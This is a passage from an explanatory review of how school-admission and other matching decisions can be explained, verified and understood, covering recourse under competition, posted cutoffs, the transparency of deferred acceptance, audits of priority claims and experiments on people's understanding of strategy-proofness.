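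In one version, applicants either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability tended to fall over time and was close to zero when about half or more of the applicants acted in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived for every ten places. The cutoff hardly moved, probably because so many people ended up exactly at it. A school that looked only at its past cutoffs would therefore have thought its advice was still reliable.

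In another version, applicants could exceed or fall short of the recommended change. When there were fewer newcomers than places, the cutoff fell. The advice was then reliable, but some people had worked harder than necessary.

Advice can also go out of date even when people aren't competing. Some changes, such as getting a degree, take years, and *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that even methods designed to give robust advice can fail if the world changes in the meantime.

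### Aiming higher

An obvious remedy is to tell people to aim above the old cutoff. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, trained a program to choose the target by trial and error in a simulated market. Some simulated applicants get discouraged and leave, some features are harder to change than others, and people can wait before reapplying. One part of the program picks a target score for everyone, and another looks for the easiest way for each person to reach it. The advice is meant to stay valid for a set number of rounds, which was one or five in the main experiments.

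They measured reliability much as Fonseca and colleagues did, but over the whole period for which the advice was supposed to hold. They also measured feasibility, the share of recently rejected applicants who came back having carried out the advice in full. Advice to reach the last cutoff had a reliability of only about 0.4. Advice from the trained program could reach well above 0.8, but fewer applicants managed to follow it. Feasibility fell more when the advice had to hold for longer or the changes were harder to make. Most of these applicants were artificial, though one further simulation started from a German credit dataset.

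Both measures are necessary. If the school told all sixty applicants to score 95, the advice would be perfectly reliable, because anyone who managed it would get in, but it would be almost useless.

Higher targets can also push up later cutoffs. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, model this as a repeated game in which only a fixed fraction of candidates can succeed. In each round, the selector recalculates the scoring weights from the average profile of the current winners. Rejected candidates then decide how much effort to make, and improving gets harder as they approach a ceiling, such as the maximum mark in an exam. The process can stop because further effort is no longer worthwhile or because the weights have shifted entirely to things candidates can't change. In the second case, there is no useful advice left to give.

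In Yang and Zhu's numerical example, candidates have a fixed grade average but can improve their score on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, up to a maximum of 340. Scores rise for about 20 rounds and then level off. The same fraction of candidates gets in at the end as at the beginning, despite the extra work. Yang and Zhu follow the scores and analyse the gap between accepted and rejected candidates, but they don't measure how often advice succeeds. Their model therefore describes how such competition can end, but not how common that outcome is.

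### Advising fewer people

In the 100-seat example, the school could have advised only 30 of the 60 applicants to reach 81. The same number would have got in, with half the effort and no disappointment among those who followed the advice. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, generalises this idea by choosing both whom to advise and what score each person should aim for.

The model covers one round of advice. The way of calculating scores stays fixed, but the cutoff moves once people have acted. The program looks for the advice that minimises

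*C* − *λV*

Here *C* is the average effort that initially rejected applicants put into changes, and *V*, the validity, is the share of them who get in after the cutoff has moved. Both include applicants who receive no advice. The number *λ* sets how much an admission is worth compared with effort. If the sixty are the only rejected applicants, *V* is 50 per cent whether the school advises all of them or only 30. Advising only 30 raises reliability, as Fonseca and colleagues define it, from 50 to 100 per cent.

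Jabbari tested the method on four real datasets about income and credit and on two artificial ones. When everyone within reach of the old cutoff was told to aim for it, they made an effort, but hardly more of them got in than if they had done nothing. A common higher target often required the least effort to reach low or medium validity. Individual targets achieved the highest validity but required more effort. On one artificial dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223 but validity only from 13.9 to 14.4 per cent.

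Not everyone follows advice, and this helps those who do. In a test on German credit data, validity, the share of all advised people who were admitted, was 31.2 per cent when everyone followed the advice and 20.9 per cent when half did. Half as many people following the advice therefore produced about two thirds as many admissions.

The objective gives no weight to people who already have a place. On Californian income data, allowing each person six times as much effort raised validity from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent. These tests admitted about 40 per cent of people, so previously rejected applicants must have taken roughly three quarters of the places from people who had previously got in. Jabbari acknowledges that people who already have places may lose them. Rejected applicants can also benefit unequally. In one test on another income dataset, the program advised 84 per cent of eligible men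 but 67 per cent of eligible women, and validity rose by 23 percentage points for men and 11 for women.

A school will also find it hard to advise only some applicants if it wants to explain its results faithfully. The 30 applicants it doesn't advise may ask why they missed out, and "you would have got in with 81" is just as true for them. If the school tells them this, it has effectively advised everyone.

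Another approach is to move capacity to where it is needed. Khotanlou and colleagues simulated 200 applicants and 15 lenders. The lenders had enough total capacity for everyone, but an applicant couldn't always get a place at the lender whose requirements they could meet most easily. With the original capacities, even the best coordinated assignment achieved only 84 per cent of the ideal welfare on credit data and 83 per cent on criminal-justice data. Moving capacity to the lenders people needed closed the gap completely. Moving capacity wouldn't be enough for a school with 160 applicants and 100 seats, which would also need more seats.

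### Recommending different schools

Advice can also cover which schools to consider. New York has more than 900 high school programmes, and families may overlook a good one nearby. The city's online tool rates an applicant's chance at each programme as high, medium or low, where "high" means at least 99 per cent. In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to recommend nearby, high-performing programmes to students from middle schools that send few pupils to such programmes.

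The first simulation used the 2024–25 applications to estimate the effect of recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student. If a fifth of the students put a recommended programme first, 7 of the 56 programmes would admit fewer than 80 per cent of the applicants with a "high" chance of admission. If half did, 15 programmes would. Students with the fewest suitable programmes nearby lost the most.

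To prevent this, the researchers capped the number of recommendations for each programme. They found the caps by rerunning the previous year's match with simulated followers and adjusting the numbers until enough "high" applicants still got in. They then spread the recommendations so that as many students as possible received at least one. These are the simulated results if a fifth of students follow a recommendation:

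| | No caps | Caps, spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 26,325 | 16,175 |
| Students who receive at least one | 11,417 | 9,804 |
| Admission rate at recommended programmes | 70% | 89% |
| Students who get a recommended programme | 1,597 | 1,744 |

With caps, more students got a recommended programme even though the city made fewer recommendations.

The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 15 programmes in the 2025–26 admissions round. Of the 444 students whose families were sent recommendations, 16.4 per cent listed a recommended programme. Of the 822 students in the control group, 10.5 per cent listed a programme they would have been recommended. In the first group, 5.6 per cent got a place in such a programme, compared with 3.3 per cent in the control group, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.071). These programmes rejected no students from the first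 group and only one from the control group, and 444 students are probably too few to cause much congestion in a city this size. The evidence that the caps work therefore comes mainly from the simulations.

The caps can also go out of date. When the researchers recalculated them with the 2025–26 applications, the cap was zero for 4 of the 15 programmes, because those programmes had become too popular to keep admitting 95 per cent of "high" applicants even without more recommendations. The number of seats also limits what recommendations can achieve. With caps strict enough for every student to follow the advice, the simulation placed 873 of 4,982 eligible students in the 15 programmes.

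### What the letter should promise

The school can check the claim "You would have been admitted with 81" by changing one score and rerunning the rule on the past round. Even if that claim is true and the school changes nothing, "You will be admitted with 81" could still be false, because it depends on people who haven't applied yet.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling people their percentage chance of success if they make certain changes by a certain date. This is better than an unconditional promise, but the percentage has to account for everyone else who receives the same advice. In the 100-seat example, the school might look at previous years and tell each applicant that reaching 81 gives her a 95 per cent chance. If all sixty believe it and reach 81, each actually has a 50 per cent chance.

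An honest letter could read: "You would have been admitted this year with a score of 81 if everyone else's scores had stayed the same. We can't promise that 81 will be enough next year. We have given this information to 60 applicants. If no more than 30 of them reach 81 and the other scores don't change, everyone who reaches it will get in. If all 60 reach it, about half will get in."

In practice the other scores will change too, so the school should add the cutoffs from recent years and say whether it expects more applicants. If it gives a percentage chance of getting in, one applicant's result can't show whether the figure was right. The school would have to check whether about half of the applicants who were given a 50 per cent chance and reached the target got in.

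## How can a person check that the explanation is true?

Ana's parents have to take the district's word for it when a letter quotes River's cutoff or lists Ana's menu. They might suspect that the district made a mistake in running deferred acceptance (DA), or that it didn't use DA at all. Hakimov and Raghavan (2025), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, call the first worry the verifiability problem and the second the transparency problem.

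Both errors and favoritism have affected school assignments. *Credibility in school choice* describes how a new computer system in Gothenburg miscalculated the distance between homes and schools in 2020, causing nearly 450 wrong assignments. In Washington, D.C., officials let politically connected families bypass the school lottery in 2015. Two years later, the new head of the school system bypassed it for his own daughter.

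### What Ana can see from Park

Suppose the district announces DA but hands out the allocation that top trading cycles (TTC) would produce, with Ben at River and Cem at Hill. Ana gets Park under either rule, so she can't tell from her own result that anything is wrong. Ben and Cem have no reason to question the allocation because they got their first choices.

River's cutoff would show that the district did not use DA. Under DA, the cutoff is first place, but now it is third place because Ben has the seat. Ana is in second place, so she has justified envy, which cannot happen under DA.

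The district could falsely post first place as the cutoff, but then Ben would have a seat without meeting it. Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, uses this point to argue that posted cutoffs let at least one applicant detect any unstable result, even if each applicant knows only her own list, priorities and placement. If the district posts a cutoff stricter than the real one, someone placed at the school will see that she doesn't meet it. If it posts the real cutoff or a looser one, anyone with justified envy will see that she qualifies for a school she prefers to her placement.

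The person who notices the lie may be Ben, who benefits from it and so may not report it. The argument also fails for empty seats, because there is no admitted child to notice the lie. If a school with 30 seats ranks applicants by exam score and admits only 25, it can post the 25th child's score as the cutoff, and the 26th will think that higher-scoring applicants filled the school. Gonczarowski and Thomas give an extreme case in which the district posts cutoffs so high that nobody gets a place anywhere. No applicant could tell from the cutoffs, the priorities and her own list that the schools were empty. Publishing how many children each school admitted would help, since the school's own staff can count them.

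Schools that reserve seats for certain groups need more than one cutoff each. Hu and Zhang, in *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions*, require that every student be able to confirm both her school and her type of seat from her own score and the published cutoffs. They prove that a rule that meets this requirement, is strategy-proof, and never assigns a student to a school she finds unacceptable must essentially be deferred acceptance with one of two particular ways of filling the seats.

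### What announcing a rule commits a district to

Möller's main model gives people more information. Everyone knows the rule and the priorities and sees the whole allocation, but each person knows only her own list. If the district announces rule *f* and hands out allocation *μ*, applicant *i* has an *innocent explanation* if there are some lists *P*′₋ᵢ for the others such that

*f*(*P*ᵢ, *P*′₋ᵢ) = *μ*

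A deviation from the rule is *safe* if everyone has an innocent explanation, whatever lists people submit. A rule is *transparent* if it has no safe deviations.

Möller proves that a deviation from DA is safe exactly when it always gives a stable allocation. If the allocation is unstable, someone can tell from her own list that DA could not have produced it, whatever lists the others submitted.

If the allocation is stable, Ana can imagine that every other child ranked their assigned school first. With those lists, DA would have produced exactly the allocation she sees. DA gives every child at least as good a place as any other stable allocation would, so the other children would all have kept their places. Ana could have done better only by taking an empty seat, which stability rules out.

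Announcing DA therefore commits the district to a stable allocation, but not always to the one DA would have chosen. The lists in Ana's market allow only one stable allocation, so someone would notice any other. But suppose Ana had put Park first. DA would then have sent Ben to River and Cem to Hill. If the district had mistakenly run the version in which schools make the offers, Ben would have gone to Hill and Cem to River. Ben would have wrongly assumed that Cem asked for River first, and Cem would have wrongly assumed that Ben asked for Hill first. Seeing the full allocation wouldn't have shown either of them the mistake.

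Organisers sometimes use a different kind of rule from the one they promised. In 1995 critics claimed that the National Resident Matching Program, which places American medical graduates in hospitals, had broken its promise to use a rule that residents couldn't manipulate. Möller reports that Roth and Peranson later confirmed the claim independently.

Deferred acceptance (DA) is fully transparent only if there is only one stable allocation, whatever preferences people list. Möller shows that this happens only when DA amounts to a serial dictatorship.

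Announcing TTC commits the district to less. Suppose it announces TTC but hands out DA's allocation for the original lists, with Ben at Hill and Cem at River. Both boys miss the trade that would have given each his first choice. Ben can suppose that Cem wanted River and kept it through his priority there, and Cem can suppose the same about Ben and Hill. A child with justified envy can recognise it from her own list and the allocation, but Ben and Cem would have to compare lists to find the missed trade.

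Möller finds that sequential dictatorships are the only efficient, strategy-proof rules that are transparent. Under these rules, people choose one at a time, and who comes next can depend on what earlier people took. The first person to be cheated knows that it was her turn and that the place she wanted was still free. For rules that involve trading, the proof cancels a trade like Ben and Cem's and shows that what each person sees is still consistent with the rule having been followed.

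The result for DA improves if families can trust the district to use some strategy-proof rule. DA is the only rule that is both stable and strategy-proof, so any deviation would be detected. Assuming strategy-proofness is reasonable for a district that secretly redesigns its rule, but after a programming error or a bribe, the rule may no longer be strategy-proof.

### Undetected favours

*Credibility in school choice* uses a narrower test, which counts a deviation only if it benefits at least one student. This test is better suited to corruption than to carelessness. Letting the schools make the offers no longer counts as a deviation, because no student gains from it. If everyone sees the whole allocation, DA passes this test completely, but TTC, immediate acceptance and efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) don't.

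The comparison changes if students see only their own results. In the paper, one rule is more credible than another if every set of submitted lists that allows an undetected favour under the first also allows one under the second. By this standard, TTC and EADA become more credible than DA.

In Ana's market, for example, an official using DA could let Ben and Cem swap places without anyone noticing. Under TTC, the boys already have their first choices, so an official could only help Ana, who wants River. Giving her River would send one of the boys to Park. Each boy has first priority at a school he prefers to Park, and TTC guarantees him that school or a better one, so the boy who was moved would notice.

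The paper suggests that TTC or EADA may therefore be preferable in practice, since real systems are closer to showing students only their own results. I doubt this should count for much, because in the example the undetected favour under DA improves two children's places and leaves Ana's unchanged, yet it counts against DA just as a bribe would. The ranking also records only whether an undetected favour is possible, not how many there are or how much harm they do. A district that publishes cutoffs is different, because River's cutoff would have exposed the swap.

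Hidden lottery numbers make results hard to verify even when everyone sees the whole allocation. If River's priorities came from its own lottery and Ana knows only her own place in it, she can't tell from Ben's assignment to River whether he was ahead of her. DA then loses its advantage over TTC and EADA. The paper recommends that a district relying on DA disclose enough about the lottery for students to verify their results. Chile's formula-based lottery numbers could help if families can recompute them.

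### What families would have to share

Families could also pool what they know. Möller summarises a separate study with Aram Grigoryan that measures how many people must combine their information to detect any deviation. Two are enough under immediate acceptance, but DA and TTC often require everyone.

Immediate acceptance is easier to check. If a child wrongly loses a seat to another child, the two can show this by comparing how high each ranked the school and what priority each has there.

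In the DA case where Ana put Park first and the district wrongly sent Ben to Hill and Cem to River, the boys can compare lists and find that each wants the other's place. They also need Ana's list to prove that the district made a mistake, because the same result would have been correct if she had put River first.

Möller also cites work by Pycia and Ünver on auditing efficient rules that no group can manipulate. They use a stricter standard called Arrovian efficiency, which requires the result to be the best in a consistent ranking of all possible allocations. They find that one person's ranking of the actual result against one alternative can reveal a violation. This helps an auditor who can ask about the right alternative, but Ana wouldn't know which one to look at.

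Gonczarowski and Thomas calculate how long a public notice must be to prove an allocation correct as well as announce it. Each applicant checks the notice against her own list. The district must be able to write a notice that everyone accepts if the allocation is correct, and at least one applicant must have grounds to object if it is wrong. Announcing the allocation through cutoffs takes only a few bits per school, but proving it correct takes at least on the order of one bit per applicant under deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and even serial dictatorship.

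To check the explanation, someone has to be able to count other people's choices. Suppose there are three schools. Central has 100 seats, and East and West have 101 each. The hundred applicants with the highest priority each list only East or only Central. The next hundred all list Central, then West. If fifty people in the first group choose East, fifty seats at Central are left for the second group. The notice has to prove that fifty seats were left, although each person in the first group knows only her own choice.

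Suppose the district used the same notice for two different sets of fifty people choosing East. Starting from the first set, if someone who belongs to only one of the sets changed her choice, the true number would become 49 or 51. Nobody would object, because each person's choice would still match a set for which they would accept the notice. To prevent this, the district needs a different notice for every possible set of fifty. There are about 10²⁹ such sets, and telling them apart takes more than 96 bits, so the notice discloses almost exactly who chose what.

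A few bits per applicant are also enough to check the allocation. For TTC, the district can publish who pointed to which school as the trades formed. For DA, it can publish the whole allocation and, for each school, the highest-priority applicant who would rather be there than at her assigned school. We then draw an arrow from each school to that applicant's assigned school. If the allocation is stable and the arrows don't form a loop, it is the one DA produces.

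In the original market, Ana would rather be at River and Cem would rather be at Hill. So River's arrow leads to Park, Hill's leads to River, and there is no circle. If Ana had put Park first and the district had sent the boys to the wrong schools, River's arrow would lead to Hill because of Ben, and Hill's would lead to River because of Cem, forming a circle that would reveal the mistake. Each child can check the notice's information about them and object if it wrongly passes them over.

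A notice for 70,000 applicants would take only 350 kilobytes, even at forty bits per applicant. The loss of privacy is a bigger drawback than the size, because everyone who reads the notice learns that Ana would rather be at River.

### Asking for one school at a time

Hakimov and Raghavan look for feedback that lets students check their results without revealing other people's preferences or the schools' priorities. They show that two methods solve this verifiability problem: publishing cutoffs, and asking students for one school at a time instead of a complete list. With the second method, Ana would ask for River and learn that it was holding a place for her. If River later rejected her, she would be told and would ask for Park. She would know why she was at Park because she had gone through each step herself.

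The two methods solve the transparency problem only when used together. In the case where Ana puts Park first and the district wants to send Ben and Cem to the wrong schools, the final cutoffs don't expose the wrong assignments, because the allocation is stable. Private feedback doesn't expose them either, because the district can tell Ben that River has rejected him and Cem that Hill has rejected him, and both will believe that someone with higher priority asked first.

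If the district also has to post cutoffs after every round, Cem or Ana can detect a false rejection of Ben. In round 1 the three children ask for three different schools. To justify rejecting Ben, the district must claim that River is holding a seat for the child it ranks first or second. Those children are Cem and Ana, and each knows they didn't ask for River.

Hakimov and Raghavan also ran a laboratory experiment based on applicant-proposing DA. According to Hakimov's summary of an earlier version, it compared different ways of running the rule and measured whether participants could use the feedback to verify their own match. The results strongly supported the proposed solutions. The verification measure concerns the first doubt, whether a result is right under the announced rule. Catching a district that has switched rules is harder, and in the example it depends on Cem or Ana paying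 attention to a school they hadn't asked for. Families would also have to respond over multiple rounds instead of submitting one list as they do now.

### Audits and cryptographic proofs

An independent auditor can rerun the rule on everyone's lists without showing them to other families. Möller reports that an audit of Chicago admissions for 2016–17 found privileged treatment, documentation errors and additional screening of applicants.

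Rerunning the allocation won't reveal a mistake in the inputs. If an auditor had rerun Gothenburg's rule with the same wrong distances, the same children would have got the wrong places. In 2020, Boston wrongly rejected dozens of applicants to its selective schools. The error came to light because a student's tutor noticed that the official admissions score didn't match the student's grades, which required no information about other applicants. An external audit followed, but in 2023 the district again miscalculated grades and misinformed dozens of students about whether they could apply. A letter should therefore state the grades, distance or sibling link the district used for that child, so the family can check them.

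A cryptographic proof could replace the rerun, so an auditor wouldn't need to see the lists. Before running DA, the district would publish a sealed digital version of every list, which it couldn't change later without detection. Each family could check that theirs was included. The district would then publish the results with a proof that they came from running DA on the sealed lists with the stated priorities and capacities. Anyone could check this proof by computer and would learn nothing about the lists beyond what the results reveal.

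Such a proof can be much shorter than Gonczarowski and Thomas's bound seems to allow, because their bound applies when no convincing false notice can exist, while cryptography only has to make one practically impossible to find. But most families would have to trust someone else's software to check the proof, and it wouldn't rule out invented applicants or false information about real ones.

### False addresses

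Sometimes the false information comes from families. *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice* (Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases in England where authorities rejected applications or withdrew school offers after investigating false addresses. In Ahmedabad, schools cancelled admissions to places for low-income families after finding false income claims, leaving it unclear who would fill the vacancies.

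A false claim can hurt others even if the person who made it gains nothing. Suppose Ana is second at River only because her parents gave a false address, and she should have been third, behind Ben. With the correct order, DA would have sent Ben to River, Cem to Hill and Ana to Park. Because of the false address, both boys get their second choice instead of their first, while Ana is at Park either way.

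Bansal and colleagues show that checking only the claims that children used at the schools they finally got can miss false claims that changed the allocation. If the district did this to save work, it would check Cem's claim at River, Ben's at Hill and Ana's at Park, and find nothing wrong.

They propose checking claims while DA is running. At each step, the district needs to check a claim only if it could affect whether the school holds or rejects the applicant, given what the district doesn't yet know about the other claims. In round 1, River would hold Ana if her address were genuine and Ben if it weren't, so the district has to check it. When Ana later applies to Park, nobody else wants the seat, so her priority there doesn't matter. After each check, the district reassesses which remaining claims could matter.

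This procedure produces the same applications and rejections as checking every claim in advance. In simulated markets with three priority levels, it required about one check per student, 76.3 per cent fewer checks than verifying every claim. The model assumes that checks are always accurate and that an applicant whose claim fails loses all special priority at that school. Under these assumptions, no family can do better by lying about its preferences or priority.

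Ana's parents can't investigate Cem's address themselves, and the district shouldn't show it to them. But after using this procedure, the district could truthfully write, "We checked every priority claim that could have changed your child's result."

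## What do people understand from these explanations?

Ana's parents may misread an explanation even if it is true and they can check it. Researchers studying explanations of joint decisions have measured three different things: whether people understand the rule, how they rank their options, and how satisfied they are with the result. People can do well on one of these and badly on another.

In most experiments on matching, participants receive an explanation of the rule before they submit their lists. The results are still relevant to Ana's letter, because a family that wonders afterwards whether another list would have helped is asking about strategy-proofness, just like a family about to fill in the form.

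### Teaching people the algorithm

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, ran an experiment with 542 people. Of these, 287 were Cornell students who came to a laboratory, and 255 were Americans who took part online over live video. Each person competed with three computerised participants for four prizes worth different amounts of money, and saw everyone's priorities but not the others' lists. The rule was always deferred acceptance (DA), but each person got only one of five descriptions:

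- the usual steps of DA
- the full menu description, including how to calculate which prizes she could get
- the menu principle alone, which says that the others' lists determine a set of obtainable prizes and that she gets the one she ranked highest
- a textbook definition, which says that no other list would get her a prize that stands higher on the list she submitted
- almost nothing, except that the process tries to give people prizes they ranked high

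None of the descriptions advised people on how to rank the prizes. After training, everyone played ten rounds for money and then answered 18 questions about strategy-proofness.

People who learned the usual steps practised them on screen. In the last exercise they worked through ten applications without help, and 76 per cent made no mistake on the first attempt. Another 8 per cent succeeded on the second. So most people can learn DA, but it takes patient coaching. The median participant in this group spent 48 minutes on the whole experiment.

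Thirteen of the 18 questions were abstract, and some came close to what Ana's parents want to know. In one, you submitted the ranking B, A, C, D and got prize C, and the question is whether you could have got A by submitting A, B, C, D. The answer is no, because C was the best prize on your menu, so A, which you ranked above C, can't have been on it. The other five questions were practical. One was whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible might sometimes have to rank the most valuable prize second or lower. The correct answer is no.

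| Description | All 18 questions correct | Practical questions correct | Honest lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual steps of DA | 56% | 25% | 56% |
| Full menu description | 58% | 32% | 50% |
| Menu principle alone | 71% | 46% | 59% |
| Textbook definition | 62% | 27% | 53% |
| Almost nothing | 54% | 19% | 48% |
| Random answers | 47% | 50% | 4% |

People who had learned the steps of DA scored only two points higher than people who had learned almost nothing, and that difference could be due to chance. On the practical questions they did much worse than they would have by guessing, and more than half got all five wrong. They firmly believed that using tactics would get them a better result.

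This is less surprising given that someone who follows the steps learns only how to calculate one result from one set of lists. To see that an honest list is always best, she would have to compare its result with that of every other list she could have submitted, whatever lists other people submitted. So showing Ana's parents the four rounds that led to Park probably wouldn't reassure them about her list.

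The full menu description was meant to make this obvious, but it was harder to learn. Only 44 per cent of the group given it completed the last exercise without a mistake on the first attempt. Gonczarowski and colleagues suspect that the details of the calculation distracted people from the principle. Explaining the principle alone worked best, although it is mathematically equivalent to the textbook definition.

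The score of 71 per cent probably overstates how well people would understand a one-sentence letter, because that group had practised on 22 questions, many of them similar to those in the final test. The textbook group practised on nearly the same questions, so the nine-point gap between the two groups is better evidence of how much the wording helped. The menu principle also helped some people more than others. The Cornell students who learned it scored 80 per cent, and the online participants 62 per cent.

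### From understanding to ranking

The share of honest lists varied much less than the test scores, from 48 to 59 per cent. People who did not list the prizes honestly most often swapped the first and second. Even when people had the highest priority for their most valuable prize, they failed to put it first 34 per cent of the time.

People who scored above 75 per cent on the test submitted honest lists 83 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who scored below 75. Among the lower scorers, it made little difference whether their scores were low or middling, so partial understanding seems to have little effect on behaviour. Even with the menu principle, only 43 per cent of people scored above 75 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of those who had learned almost nothing.

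Gonczarowski and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and people took the test after they had played, so the comparison can't prove that understanding made them honest. If understanding did make them honest, the extra 38 per cent of people above the line, each about 36 points more likely to be honest, would raise the overall share who were honest by about 14 points, but the actual difference was 11.

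In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, Katuščák and Kittsteiner (2024) found a clearer effect on behaviour with top trading cycles (TTC). They gave participants the menu principle and put the calculation in an optional appendix. More people submitted honest lists than with the usual description, especially those who were good with numbers. The experiment measured only what people submitted, so it doesn't show whether they understood why honesty was safe.

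An honest list is weak evidence of understanding, because people naturally list things in the order they like them. Guillen and Veszteg (2025), in *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets*, tested this by reversing the order of the lists in DA and TTC. In theory, an honest participant only has to turn her list upside down, but fewer people reported their preferences honestly under reversed DA. Explicit advice can also raise the number of honest lists, perhaps only because people trust whoever gives it.

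Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents in and around Colchester, England, and 216 students for an experiment. Participants competed in groups of 18 for 18 seats at seven imaginary schools, and most could earn £55 by getting their first choice. Each submitted one list of schools, as families do.

| Rule | Honest lists | Worse off through a false list | Better off through a false list |
|---|---|---|---|
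| DA, parents | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Efficiency-adjusted DA, parents | 29% | 27% | 0% |
| Rank-minimising rule, parents | 23% | 41% | 6% |
| DA, students | 22% | 20% | 0% |

The differences in honesty between the rules, and between parents and students under DA, could be due to chance. The rates are low partly because a list counted as honest only if all seven schools were in the right order. A parent who swapped the last two schools counted as dishonest, which helps explain why about three quarters of parents departed from their true order under DA but only 13 per cent did worse because of it. Those parents lost more than two places on average.

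Parents and students made different mistakes. Some participants had high enough priority at their favourite school to be guaranteed a seat if they listed it first. Under deferred acceptance, a third of these students put another school first, but only one of the 24 parents did.

Freer and colleagues think gross misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the false lists, because 88 per cent of participants passed a quiz on the rule. That inference looks weak given the Cornell experiment, where people calculated DA without a mistake and still believed that tactics could help. Parents may know exactly how a school rejects an applicant and still submit a false list on purpose, wrongly expecting to benefit. People who did better on a visual-puzzle test of intelligence were less likely to submit honest lists.

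### Reasons that any fair rule would give

The explanations so far describe the rule or one of its properties. Another approach, from research on voting, starts with the result and looks for principles that require it.

Researchers call such principles axioms. In 2020 Boixel and Endriss proposed that a computer could use them to justify an election result. *Explainability in Social Choice* (Endriss, 2022) defines a justification as a few axioms that people might accept, together with applications of those axioms to particular votes. The applications must leave only one possible result, and each one must be necessary. At least one voting rule must also satisfy all the axioms, because otherwise they would rule out every result and a program could use them to "justify" anything.

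Suppose two friends rank three films. One submits A, B, C and the other B, A, C.

1. Both prefer A to C. If a rule respects unanimous preferences, it can't choose C.
2. If we swap the names of films A and B and then swap the two friends, we get the same votes back. A rule that treats the films alike and the friends alike must therefore choose both A and B or neither.
3. The rule has to choose something, so the result is a tie between A and B.

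We didn't need to know which rule the friends used. Every rule that satisfies these axioms gives the same result.

Finding such arguments for real elections takes a lot of computing. *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) made the search fast enough for some practical uses. The program's output still needs work before anyone can read it, because a list of axioms and votes doesn't show how they combine to force the result, as Endriss (2024) notes in a set of slides.

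*Justification of Matching Outcomes* (Loustalot Knapp, 2022) applied the idea to one-to-one matching in which both sides have preferences. Since people get different results and may care only about their own, her program justifies one part of the outcome at a time.

If we treat the priorities in Ana's market as the schools' preferences, stability is the only axiom we need to explain why she isn't at River. If she were, either Ben or Cem would be at Park. If Cem were at Park, he would prefer River, where he ranks above Ana. If Ben were at Park, Cem would be at Hill, and Ben would prefer Hill, where he ranks above Cem. Either way, one of the boys would have justified envy, which stability rules out.

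This argument is much shorter than the chain of rejections, and Ana's parents might well find it easier to follow. They would still have to trust the district about what the boys listed, and they wouldn't learn from it how the district decided. If the district had used TTC, Ana would also be at Park, and every sentence of the argument would still be true. But Ben would be at River, where he ranks below her, so the district would be defending her result with a principle that its own allocation had broken.

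Some researchers see an advantage in explanations that don't depend on how the result was produced. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) explains the election of a committee by dividing an imaginary budget among the voters. Supporters of the winning candidates pay for their seats, and no losing candidate's supporters have enough left to buy that candidate a seat. An auditor can use this method to check whether voters had roughly equal influence, even if nobody knows how the committee was chosen. But several budgets may fit the same committee, so none has to match how the decision was made.

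### Satisfaction with an unknown rule

In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) tested whether reasons of this kind make people happier with a result. Each of the 465 participants played one of 29 voters choosing the best of three imaginary cereal brands. Participants received a preference ranking of the brands and a bonus that depended on the winner's place in it. The winner was never the participant's first choice.

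Participants saw all the votes and then the winner, but the researchers never told them the voting rule. Some also saw a list of reasons for the result. In one version, other people had suggested and selected the reasons, and in another, a program had generated them from six criteria, such as the number of first places or the results of head-to-head comparisons. The program left out any criterion on which the winner trailed another brand.

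Two sets of votes appeared twice, with a different winner each time. In one set, the winner was a brand with 13 first places for some participants and a brand with 11 for others. The second brand had the fewest last places and would have beaten the first by 15 votes to 14 in a head-to-head comparison. The program could give true reasons for either winner.

Explanations improved satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's last choice. The program's reasons did about as well as the human ones on both measures, and they left fewer people thinking another brand should have won.

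None of this shows that participants understood the decision. They had no rule to understand, and anyone who had seen the reasons for one winner would have been just as ready for the opposite result. In terms of the four tests, the reasons are true but consistent with more than one result. Satisfaction ratings can't detect this, because people judge whether the reasons sound fair and can't tell whether those reasons affected the decision.

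A more faithful explanation could make people less satisfied. Under immediate acceptance, Ben's parents would probably rather read that Hill was full than that Ben would have got a seat there if they had listed it first.

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) measured people's satisfaction and their desire to complain. In four settings, participants were more satisfied with explanations that compared the chosen solution with an alternative than with a simpler baseline. Less desire to complain is a good sign only if the decision was correct. When Gothenburg assigned children to the wrong schools, for example, a good explanation would have made their parents want to complain more.

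Asking people whether they understand isn't a reliable substitute for testing them. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) compared three ways of explaining how a city might choose projects for its budget, and asked participants how well they understood the methods. But in the Cornell experiment, someone who had just calculated a deferred acceptance (DA) allocation perfectly might honestly have said that she understood the method, and then got all five practical questions wrong.

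### Explaining matchings to planners

*MatchXplain* (Hosseini, Jing and Singh, 2025) describes a tool whose name suggests it might help Ana. A planner can upload everyone's preferences to a website, which measures how popular each option is, how similar people's lists are and how many ties they contain. It then runs up to five matching algorithms and compares the results in charts, for example by the number of people who envy someone else.

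MatchXplain measures a school's popularity by giving points for each position on a list. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, River would score 5, Hill 3 and Park 1. These scores are more precise than what the clerk told Ana's parents, but they still don't explain why Cem got the seat. A graph of the DA allocation could also show that Ben and Cem would like to swap places. This would help a district choose between rules, but it wouldn't tell Ana what would have had to change for her to get River. Hosseini and colleagues plan to have the tool suggest changes to the inputs, such as the number of seats, which would come closer to telling her that. They don't report any tests with users.

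### Letters that nobody has tested

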